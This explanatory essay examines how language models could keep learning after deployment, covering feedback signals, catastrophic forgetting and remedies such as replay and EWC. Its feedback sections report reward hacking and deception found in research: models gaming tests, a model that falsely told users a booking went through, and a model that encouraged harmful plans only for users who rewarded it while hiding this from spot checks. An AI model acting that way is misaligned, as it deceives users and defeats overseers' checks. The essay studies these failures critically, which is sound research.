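Other signals don't depend on what people say. The code editor Cursor learns from which of its suggested edits programmers accept, on more than 400 million requests a day by Patel's figure. Software tests return results within minutes, and the results are hard to dispute, but a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a signal without doing what it was meant to measure. Outcomes such as a paid invoice, a won court case or a profitable year are closest to what an employer wants, but they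 may take months to arrive.

| Signal | How often it comes | Why it may mislead | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | When a user bothers to give one | Users rate what they can see, and some are just being kind | Flatter the user or hide a failure |
| Corrections and other replies | In most conversations | Politeness, sarcasm, comments on an earlier answer | Steer the user away from complaining |
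| Edits kept or undone | Within seconds, for most suggestions | Users keep text they haven't checked | Suggest only small, safe changes |
| Test results | Whenever the software runs | Tests miss whatever nobody thought to check | Satisfy the tests without solving the problem |
| Later outcomes | After weeks or months | Many other things affect them | Undercharge, so that customers pay sooner |

The frequent signals are mostly the ones furthest from what the employer wants. Tests are the main exception, which helps explain why so much recent training has been in programming, but most office work has no test suite.

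### One reward for hundreds of actions

Suppose the only feedback on a long job is whether it succeeded. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the weights then change as follows:

w_new = w_old + η · (R − b) · (g_1 + … + g_T)

Here R is the reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and b is the average reward on jobs of this kind. T is the number of actions, and g_t is now the direction of weight change that makes action t more likely. The multiplier R − b is the same for every action, so a success makes the mistakes in a job more likely along with the good decisions, and a failure makes both less likely.

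Over many jobs the errors average out, but slowly. Imagine a job of 301 actions, each equally likely to help or to hurt, which succeeds if more of them help than hurt. One particular action decides the result only when the other 300 split evenly, and that happens about 4.6% of the time. In all other cases the result matches the action by luck, half the time. The chance that the result gives the right verdict on this action is therefore

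0.046 + 0.954 × 0.5 ≈ 0.523

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Telling 52.3% from 50% with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about (1 / 0.023)², or roughly 1,900, jobs that involve the same choices. Even then, the results for about 7 of the 301 actions would point the wrong way by chance.

Real jobs are less uniform than this. If invoices without a purchase order number are always sent back, a few comparisons may be enough to expose the mistake. The clerk doesn't need any comparisons, because the port authority emails her to say what is missing.

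Developers can get closer to the clerk's method by having a second model judge each step. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the judge score each action by what follows it, such as an error message or a changed screen, and adds that score to the result of the whole task. Adding the step scores raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 for agents that use software tools, but only from 0.31 to 0.33 for agents that operate a graphical interface. The judge needs extra hardware, and its mistakes go into the training.

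Patel prefers a signal that needs no reward. At the end of a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as a teacher, and the same model without that context, the student, learns to match the teacher's predictions. This method, called on-policy self-distillation, gives a separate correction for every token. It works only if the model drew the right conclusions from the session. Patel also says that once the student makes a mistake, the teacher's corrections to everything after it are of little use, because the teacher would never have followed that path.

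### Many copies that each learn little

Hinton's argument is about how many copies can share what they learn. Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, replied that pooling what a thousand copies learn gains little if each learns far less from an experience than a person would. According to Patel's essay, models in training learn a millionth as efficiently as a person. At that rate, if a thousand copies each had as much experience as one clerk, together they would learn a thousandth of what the clerk did. A million copies would be needed to match the clerk.

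Patel's figure is rough, and a model that can already write invoices has less to learn than one starting from nothing. The objection is also much weaker when the same lesson comes up everywhere. Cursor gets 400 million requests a day, so it needs to learn very little from each. But hardly any copy except the wholesaler's will ever encounter the port authority's rule. Patel observes that the online learning systems companies have shipped so far learn one thing across millions of users, and that none has learned different things for different users.

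When experience is scarce, a developer can get more by having a model repeat the same task, though only some tasks allow this. Patel argues that being able to repeat a task matters as much as being able to tell clearly whether an attempt succeeded. A company that wants a model to program better can make a thousand identical copies of a software project and let a thousand agents attempt the same change. Two rounds would supply the 1,900 jobs in the calculation above. It is just as clear whether an order from an online shop has succeeded, but Amazon would notice a thousand agents going through its checkout and block them. Developers have to build imitations of the websites instead, which takes a lot of work. Patel thinks this is one reason models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming.

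Many jobs can't even be imitated for training. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to the candidate's strategy, or send the port authority 1,900 versions of the same invoice. Patel says the leading developers are betting on transfer, the idea that a model trained on enough repeatable tasks would become good at working out the unrepeatable ones as it goes. He calls this an open empirical question.

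Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that present methods would need millions of recorded attempts at every job. But it predicts that AI systems will take over AI research first, inside data centers, and invent a learning method that needs no more experience than a person does. Such a method could work far outside the tasks it was developed on, because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero can train a network to master either game. A thousand people in the same job could record about 300 years of experience in four months, which would be enough for an efficient learner.

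The point about transfer is good, but the reply concerns a later generation of systems and relies on AI systems succeeding at research while they still learn inefficiently. Forethought grants that a lack of data might significantly delay this stage, and says it is unclear how much less data language models need in training than they used to. A better learner would also still need a verdict on its work. The clerk learns from very few cases, but she still has to find out which invoices were wrong.

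### Two systems that learn during use

Two experiments from 2026 show how much a model can learn from a little experience with current methods. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service for agents that get only one attempt at each task, as they do at work. That limit rules out popular algorithms such as GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same task.

The service stores each attempt and its reward in a buffer, while a separate process continually trains on random samples from it. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The server loads each new version of the adapter while still answering requests. An attempt stays in the buffer for a limited number of updates, so the model can learn from it more than once. When Fallah and colleagues trained with the REINFORCE++ algorithm, raising this limit from 1 to 25 improved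 results, but training became unstable at 50. At that limit, the old attempts differed too much from on-policy data, which is data produced by the version of the model being trained.

In the test, Qwen3-8B had to obey several complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved. The results below were measured after 100 scenarios and averaged over nine trials.

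| Method | Rules obeyed at the end | Loss on earlier scenarios (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier examples in context | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| Training on rewards (REINFORCE++) | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| Training on rewards (PPO) | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation from written feedback | 75.2% | 4.2 |

A busy copy might encounter a hundred scenarios in a week, so Huszár's objection doesn't rule out this kind of fast learning. The advantage of written feedback over bare rewards also fits the calculation about credit assignment. However, an automatic checker judged every attempt, and the invoicing copy has no such checker. The comparison with putting examples in context is weak, because the 8-billion-weight model did worse with examples than without them, so it probably wasn't using them well. The figures for forgetting cover only earlier scenarios of the same kind,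 so they don't show whether the model's French got worse.

Wang and colleagues had no such checker for conversations. Their system serves OpenClaw, an assistant that carries out tasks on a user's own computer. After each of the assistant's turns, a judge model uses the user's reaction to vote several times on whether the turn was good, bad or neither, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reaction contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses it into a hint. The model then produces its predictions again with the hint in its context, and the new predictions serve as the teacher for self-distillation. The system learns from both votes and hints because hints contain far more information, but many reactions, such as "thanks", contain no correction.

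A larger model played three users who worked on school mathematics. A student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated their preference in their opening message. The table shows the average number of sessions before the assistant's first response satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions. Mem0 and Cognee are memory tools that store notes without changing the model's weights.

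| Method | Three users sharing one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Changing the weights was no faster than taking notes with one user, but it was clearly faster when three users shared one model. The memory tools gained almost nothing from the sharing. This is a small piece of direct evidence for pooling, since each user's sessions helped the others. But three users also produce training samples faster than one, which may account for much of the gain. The three users' wishes also never conflicted, whereas the wholesaler's and the builders' merchant's rules would.

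Ten sessions is still a lot for a preference that fits in one line, and a human assistant would need one or two. A model could also easily satisfy these preferences without grading any better. The teaching assistant rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens, and the test measured friendliness by phrases such as "well done!".

### Learning to please the user

That weakness becomes dangerous when the signal is a person's approval. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again on those.

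In one setting the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and within a few rounds the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist to support harmful plans, such as going back to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing, so the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably miss this. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed.

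Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which helped only in part. They made ordinary safety examples up to three quarters of the training data, but the harmful behavior remained. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

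All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed them so that bad behavior would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that training will produce bad behavior if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. There is some reason to expect real users to reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that users trusted the flattering models more.

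However, the flattery may not come from approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure flattery in three open models after each stage of training. Before any training on human preferences, flattery was already at least 92% of its level afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence against the common view that preference training is the main cause. But developers had prepared the preference datasets in advance, so unlike in the earlier experiment, the models couldn't adjust to the people judging them over repeated rounds.

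Kongsilp tested such a loop over much longer periods and found a different failure. Models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights worked on 30 tasks a day, and each night an adapter was trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. In a simulated online shop, a model that learned from the true outcomes rose from a score of 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work reached an average of 55 in the first week and fell to 27 by the end of the second. Five other models also received the user's comments before judging themselves, and after a year their average was 5.

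Kongsilp then had a separate model judge the attempts from the customers' reactions alone. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night. In each, the judge had accepted between one and three failed attempts because the customer, before leaving, had warmly thanked the assistant for trying, and the assistant soon stopped buying anything. A stricter judge, which first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict, kept four of five runs between 53 and 60 for two weeks. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22 because they had too few lessons, although the lessons were still mostly correct.

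The shop's customers knew what they had received, but customers in a customer-service test could not see whether the agent had really changed their booking. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The agent didn't need to manipulate customers for this to happen. Larger models may judge better, and Kongsilp designed the shop's customers, but a reaction can't contain information that the customer doesn't have. Similarly, the wholesaler's manager can't react to mistakes in invoices she hasn't opened.

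### Permission to use the work

Even a good signal is useless if the developer isn't allowed to train on the session. Patel complains that developers use 30–50% of their computing to serve users and learn almost nothing from it, although only real work reveals how organizations operate and where the model goes wrong. Much of that work belongs to customers who don't want to share it, since a firm's knowledge may be all that sets it apart from its competitors. Forethought describes refusal as the strong default among businesses in September 2026, when the winning sales pitch is a promise never to train on their data.

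Excluding business sessions from training removes the long-running jobs, along with their corrections, the edits that users kept and the eventual payments. Conversations with consumers who agree to training would remain, but few of those show how an organization such as a port authority handles purchase orders.

Forethought doesn't expect the refusals to last. An AI company could offer a firm more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than inside one business. Some owners would still refuse because they want to run their own firm, and employees may resist training their replacements. Forethought is more convinced by an arrangement in which the developer trains a model on a firm's data for only that firm to use.

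The wholesaler would then have its own fork, which would have learned the port authority's rule, and its price list would stay private. But no other customer would benefit from what the fork learned, and Forethought accepts that learning would be slower than with pooled data. Kongsilp goes further, with small models meant to run and train on the user's own device, so that nothing the user says leaves the device and no other copy learns from it.

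## Why training on new lessons damages old ones

Even if the wholesaler accepts its own fork of the model, and the developer has a clean set of corrected invoices to train it on, the training might make the fork lose its French. The clerk would still know French after a month of purchase orders. The model might forget because of its update rule, and a model with only two weights is enough to show how.

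### Two tasks and two weights

The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its loss is half the squared error:

y = w1 · x1 + w2 · x2

loss = ½ · (y − t)²

Here t is the target, the output the model should give. The slope of the loss for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input, so g1 = (y − t) · x1 and g2 = (y − t) · x2.

Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. The weights (1, 1) solve it, because 1 + 1 = 2. The developer then trains the model only on task B, which has the input (1, 0) and the target 3. The model's output is 1, so the error is −2. The slope is −2 for w1 and 0 for w2, because w2's input is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises to 1.2, then to 1.38, and keeps approaching 3, while w2 stays at 1. At the weights (3, 1), the model solves task B, but its output on task A is now 4 and its loss on that task has risen from 0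 to 2.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) give the correct outputs of 2 on task A and 3 on task B. Training on B didn't find these weights because B's gradient carries no information about A. To keep A's output correct, w2 had to fall as w1 rose, but the slope of B's loss with respect to w2 was zero at every step, so w2 never changed.

If the developer trains on A again, the weights move from (3, 1) to (2, 0), which makes the model worse at B. Another round of B moves them to (3, 0), where the loss on A is 0.5. After one more round of A and then B, the loss on A is down to 0.125, and with further rounds the weights gradually approach (3, −1). Ordinary training mixes all its subjects from the start, which is how one model can learn French and tax law in the same run.

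For larger models there is a general estimate. At weights that solve task A, the slope of A's loss is zero, so the damage from a small change depends on how sharply the loss bends:

increase in A's loss ≈ ½ · Δwᵀ · H · Δw

Δw is the list of weight changes, and H is the curvature of A's loss, a table with one entry for every pair of weights. In the example, all four entries of H are 1. The change (2, 0), which training on B produced, gives ½ × 4 = 2, exactly the loss above. The change (2, −2), which leads to (3, −1), gives 0, although it is longer. So the damage depends on the direction of the change as well as its length.

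If task A had used only the second input, training on B would not have harmed it. A network with billions of weights has many directions in which it can change without harming a given ability. But it also has many abilities, and training on purchase orders alone does not steer it toward a direction that harms none of them. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes a team that improves a model's mathematics and then finds it slightly worse at creative writing, programming and a dozen other things. The paper overstates the case when it calls such damage inevitable.

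### Forgetting in early networks and in brains

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums such as 1 + 4, then on sums such as 2 + 4. As the network learned the second set, it forgot the first. They called this catastrophic interference. Children do not forget how to add one when they learn to add two, so the result was evidence against such networks as models of human memory.

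In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids the problem with two learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records single episodes quickly. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns slowly from many episodes that the hippocampus replays to it, partly during sleep. The replayed episodes mix old experience with new, so the neocortex can find settings that suit both, much as alternating between A and B led the two weights to (3, −1).

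In this account, a language model's context resembles the hippocampus because it takes in a new fact at once, and its weights resemble the neocortex. But a deployed model with fixed weights has no process for moving facts from its context into its weights.

### Measuring forgetting

Researchers usually train a model on several tasks in order and test it on all the tasks so far after each one. Suppose the wholesaler's fork learns invoices, then tax returns, then customer emails, with these results:

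| After training on | Invoices | Tax returns | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 90% | – | – |
| Tax returns | 80% | 85% | – |
| Emails | 60% | 87% | 93% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (60 + 87 + 93) / 3 = 80%. Backward transfer compares the last row with the score on each earlier task just after the model had learned it:

backward transfer = ((60 − 90) + (87 − 85)) / 2 = −14 percentage points

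A negative figure means forgetting. Each measure can mislead on its own. An average of 80% looks respectable even though the model now gets four invoices in ten wrong, and a model that never learns anything has a backward transfer of zero, which indicates no forgetting. Neither measure would show that the fork's French had got worse, because French was not one of the three tasks. The developer can detect that only by testing older abilities before the sequence begins and again at the end.

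### Twenty facts in a row

Adding one fact at a time is about the simplest form of continual learning. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They invented facts that mostly contradict what the model had already learned, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each of twenty facts, they trained a new low-rank adapter and merged it into the weights before training on the next fact.

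In one version of the experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on the same statement in two fixed formats. In another, they used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in a practical situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule. They then asked questions that had not appeared in training, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the model to conclude that the vessel would melt, while lenient marking required only that it state the relevant fact.

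Immediately after learning a fact from repeated statements, the model scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. It could recite the fact but often couldn't use it. Training on varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points, while eight times as much training on the repeated statement brought no consistent improvement.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried self-distillation, in which the teacher had the new fact in its context. The student learned either from answers the teacher had written in advance or from its own answers. The table shows strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts after the model had learned the twentieth.

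| Training method | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 27–31% |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

A second set of invented facts gave similar results for the two kinds of fine-tuning, 2.9% and 36.8%. So even the best method lost more than half of the answers after twenty facts. In an ordinary month, the model would have to retain the port authority's rule through many more lessons than that.

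In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, then ten others, and varied the training data for each part. This separated the effect of how the model learned the first fact from the effect of the later training. These are the strict scores on the original fact, based on 24 different originals.

| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
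|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Careful teaching of the original fact made no clear difference to whether it survived, which depended on the training for later facts. The second-order estimate suggests a possible reason, since the change Δw that does the damage comes entirely from the later training. So a developer cannot permanently protect the wholesaler's lesson just by teaching it well, because training on every later customer's lessons must also avoid damaging it.

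The varied examples may have done better partly because they changed the weights less. Training for 24 steps on one sentence changed the weights more than training for 24 steps on different sentences, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference.

### Lost answers that leave a trace

A model that no longer gives an answer may still have some record of it. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact, on a scale where 0 was the original model and 1 was the model just after it had learned the fact. By the end of the runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every strict question about a fact. The median for these cases was still 0.69, so most of the increase in probability had survived.

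Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The model seems to have learned to respond to questions in general with the newer material. Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar when their fine-tuned model gave names from its training whatever the question.

This evidence that a trace survives is indirect. It rests on one statement per fact, and a statement about Zorvathine can stay more probable simply because the model has become familiar with the invented word. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone can recover the lost answers. An invoice without its purchase order number comes back to the wholesaler whether the model has erased the rule or merely fails to use it. The distinction matters more to the developer, because restoring access to a lesson might take much less training than teaching it again.

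Access cannot explain everything, because the model also got worse at things unrelated to the facts. After it learned twenty facts from varied examples, its score on 100 general questions, mostly school mathematics and academic knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Putting the same twenty sentences in its context would have taken up a tiny part of it and done no damage. Even the damaged model used the facts better from its context. It answered 77% of the questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge when the relevant fact was in the prompt, compared with about 46% from the weights alone.

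### Forgetting and the distance a model moves

If the size of an update matters, a developer needs a way to measure it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the best measure is how much the model's answers to the new task have shifted. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible answer y:

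KL = Σ p_old(y) · log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the old model gives each half the time. The divergence between the old and new models is 0.02 if training shifts the split to 60% and 40%, but 1.61 if it shifts the split to 99% and 1%, even though the new model is always right in both cases.

In a small experiment on this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simple network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and then on digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. One supervised version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, which forced the network far from its old answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity, so the network could stay closer to its old answers.

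The network trained with reinforcement learning forgot less about clothing. A curve based only on how far a network's answers about digits had shifted accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. The researchers then worked out which fully correct labels would shift the answers least. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the advantage came from staying close to the old answers and not from reinforcement learning as such.

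The same relationship held in language models, but it was weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with many settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The shift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. A developer can calculate the shift without any data from the old tasks, which is useful when nobody can list everything the model was able to do.

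Changes in the weights were poorer predictors. In the small network, their total size accounted for 34% of the variation. This rose to 58% when changes that mattered for the old task were counted more heavily. This weighting resembles the second-order estimate, so the result is a reason to be cautious about using that estimate for large changes. The weighting may also have been too crude. If it considers each weight separately, as such methods often do, it will predict a loss of 4 for the harmless change (2, −2) in the two-weight example.

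The shift in answers doesn't fully explain the damage either. Both (3, 1) and (3, −1) shift the output on task B equally, from 1 to 3, but only one ruins task A. The link between larger shifts and more damage should therefore be most reliable among methods that train only on new material. It might not hold for replay, a remedy that mixes in old examples. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older abilities.

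In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but in their experiments the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold. They trained models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on other tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 28 to 39 percentage points lower on the other tasks. Reinforcement learning lowered its scores by at most 3.4 points with the GRPO algorithm and at most 7.7 with REINFORCE, an older and simpler one. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 6 to 29 points from the same supervised training, so the damage also depends on the model.

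When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for supervised training, the models forgot less but performed worse on the new task, even after more passes through the data.

### Forgetting in models that developers have released

These experiments use narrow lessons and few precautions. Developers preparing a model for release usually train it on a broader mixture, and the model may forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 open models with the versions they came from, using questions from twelve public benchmarks. The training between versions included further reading in programming or mathematics, and practice in following instructions and in reasoning.

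Harmon and colleagues compared the answers question by question, because an average can hide losses. If a model forgets 10% of the answers and learns another 10%, its score stays the same, but a customer who needed one of the lost answers is no better off. They also allowed for luck in multiple-choice tests:

forgetting = F − (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

F is the share of questions that changed from right to wrong, the two a's are the scores before and after training, and k is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 70% both times on questions with four options, and 10% of its answers change from right to wrong. The correction is 0.3 / 3 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the model has actually forgotten the answers to 7% of the questions. Harmon and colleagues use "backward transfer" to mean only the gains, while the measure above combines gains and losses.

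All but four of the models forgot 13% or less. The worst, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in mathematics, forgot 28.8%. Two models trained to reason about code forgot 14.9% and 17.7%, which Harmon and colleagues link to the models' narrow training data. The 32-billion-weight OpenThinker2, trained on a broader mixture, forgot 2.9%. INTELLECT-2 forgot the least, 1.3%, but Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training had hardly changed the model.

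Many models also gained a lot, especially in mathematics and logic. DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 8B forgot 9.3% and gained 15.4%. This is often a good trade for a developer, though it can be a bad one for an individual user. The benefit to developers explains why companies keep training models in stages despite the risk.

Part of the measured loss occurred because some models had stopped following the test's instructions, not because they had lost knowledge. The coding models sometimes put their answer inside code, or wrote a number when the question asked for an option's letter. After extra training on code, one general model seemed to forget far more when the researchers asked it questions directly than when they first showed it examples of the right format. As with the invented facts, training had changed how the model responded as well as what it knew.

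This study is the best evidence that further training doesn't always ruin a model. But it covers large rounds of training on data a developer chose in advance, not a stream of small updates based on whatever customers needed that week.

### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old abilities, a network can gradually become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The two-weight model forgets but never loses plasticity, because it can relearn either task wherever its weights end up.

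Larger networks can become less able to learn. Many contain units that add up their weighted inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. If training makes a unit's sum negative for every input, its output is always zero and so is the slope for each of its weights. Gradient descent then stops changing those weights, and the unit is dead. A network with many dead units has fewer weights it can adjust to learn something new.

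In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, such as telling one kind of object from another in photographs. They tested each network on the task it had just learned, so the results did not measure forgetting. The networks got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network with far less capacity. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevented much of the decline.

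The two problems call for different tests. An invoicing model that keeps all its old skills but needs more corrections each month may be losing plasticity, and measuring backward transfer would not reveal it. To detect the decline, a developer would have to record how much training each new lesson took, over far more than twenty facts. Dohare and colleagues used smaller networks that started from random weights, so we can't infer from their result how soon, if ever, a large pretrained language model would decline in the same way.

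### Larger models and longer sequences

The language models in these experiments had between 1 and 32 billion weights, and the strongest evidence of severe forgetting comes from models with no more than 8 billion. Results conflict on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues mostly found slightly less forgetting in larger models. Instruction training made Qwen 2.5 lose 8.5% of answers at 3 billion weights and 6.7% at 32 billion. They cite earlier work in which larger pretrained networks also forgot less, but also a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which forgetting got worse with size. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions. The larger models started out more capable, but all three sizes lost about the same amount of older ability for a given gain in the new one.

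A frontier model may also do better because it has less to learn. The invented facts contradicted what Qwen3 already knew, whereas a strong model understands purchase orders and needs only to connect one customer with an existing habit, which could be a very small change. But many lessons from work contradict a model's expectations, which is why somebody had to correct it. Shenfeld and colleagues say it is still unknown how the relationship they describe behaves at frontier scale.

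Less is known about long sequences of updates, which matter more for a model that learns every week. Most of these language-model experiments measured a single round of training, and the longest sequence contained twenty facts. If each weekly update removed 1% of a model's remaining older abilities and nothing restored them, the model would have about 59% of them after a year, though no single test before release would look alarming. Losses may not build up this way, since a later update can restore what an earlier one damaged, as happened when training alternated between A and B.

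## Methods for adding lessons while keeping old abilities

In the two-weight model, training on task B ruined performance on task A because B's slopes contain no information about A. A method for preventing forgetting must either restore that information or limit how much training without it can damage performance on A.

### Replay

The simplest way to bring it back is replay, in which the model trains on old examples along with the new ones. Suppose each step in the two-weight model adds up the slopes from one example of A and one of B, with a learning rate of 0.1. At (1, 1) the error on A is zero, so the first step moves the weights to (1.2, 1), as it did without replay. A's output is now 2.2, so its slope is 0.2 for each weight, while B's slopes are −1.8 and 0. The sums are −1.6 and 0.2, so the next step moves the weights to (1.36, 0.98). The second weight has started to fall, which it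 never did when the model trained on B alone. Further steps take the weights to (3, −1), which solves both tasks.

Replay also has some of the best evidence from models of a useful size. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues took a model with 10 billion weights, already trained on about 300 billion tokens of English text, and trained it on about 300 billion more. One in twenty of these tokens came from the old collection and the rest from a new one. They also raised the learning rate at the start of the new training and then lowered it again. The model did about as well as one trained from scratch on both collections, with roughly half the computing. When they moved a much smaller model from English to German, a quarter of the text in the new training was English.

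A week of corrected invoices is a much smaller update, and replay protects only the abilities that the old examples exercise. If a batch has 64 examples and one in twenty is old, about three old examples must represent French, tax law and everything else. Over 1,000 batches that makes 3,200 old examples, enough for many abilities but not all. The developer also needs the old data. A firm that downloads an open model usually gets the weights without the training text, so it would need the model to write substitute examples, which would preserve the model's errors too. Every old example also takes computing that could have gone to a new one.

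Replay can't correct a bad lesson either. Williams and colleagues' model learned harmful behavior from users' approval, and mixing ordinary safety examples into its training didn't remove that behavior. The model could probably fit both the safety examples and the examples users approved of, by behaving well in the situations the safety examples covered and badly with the users who rewarded it.

### Penalties on changing important weights

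A developer who can't keep the old data can keep a summary of which weights it depended on. This is the idea of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Training on the new task then minimizes

loss = L_new(w) + (λ/2) · Σ_i F_i · (w_i − w_i,old)²

Here L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, w_i,old is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how important weight i was to the old task. The developer estimates it by running the model on the old task and averaging the squared slope of the log-probability of its answers with respect to w_i. A weight that strongly affects the old answers gets a high F_i, so changing it incurs a large penalty, while the other weights can still change to fit the new task.

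In the two-weight model, both weights have an importance of 1 for task A. With a penalty strength of λ = 1, B pulls the first weight toward 3 and the penalty pulls it equally hard toward 1, so it stops at 2. B does not pull on the second weight, so the penalty keeps it at 1. The resulting weights, (2, 1), solve neither task. A's output is 3 instead of 2 and B's is 2 instead of 3, giving a loss of 0.5 on each. Raising λ to 9 gives (1.2, 1), which lowers A's loss to 0.02 but raises B's to 1.62, so changing λ only shifts the error from one task to the other.

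The penalty fails here because it is calculated for each weight separately. Task A only requires the two weights to sum to 2, so a fall in the second can offset a rise in the first. The full curvature table H from the second-order estimate captures this relationship, and a penalty of ½ · Δwᵀ · H · Δw would lead training to (3, −1). But H has an entry for every pair of weights, which means 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

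The diagonal penalty (elastic weight consolidation, or EWC) does help in large networks, which have more room for harmless changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on ten Atari video games, switching from one to another. They scored each game so that human-level play earned one point, for a maximum of ten. Without the penalty, the total stayed below one because the network kept forgetting the games it had learned. With the penalty, it learned to play several of them, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) had language models with 3 and 8 billion weights sort texts into a growing list of categories. EWC was less accurate than the method they proposed.

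EWC needs no old data during the new training, but it must store every weight's old value and importance. For Llama 3 70B at 2 bytes per number, that takes 280 GB on top of the model. In *RL's Razor*, weight changes adjusted for importance predicted forgetting less well than the shift in the model's answers did.

### Adapters and sparse updates

Instead of making some changes expensive, a developer can rule most of them out. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

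W_new = W + B · A

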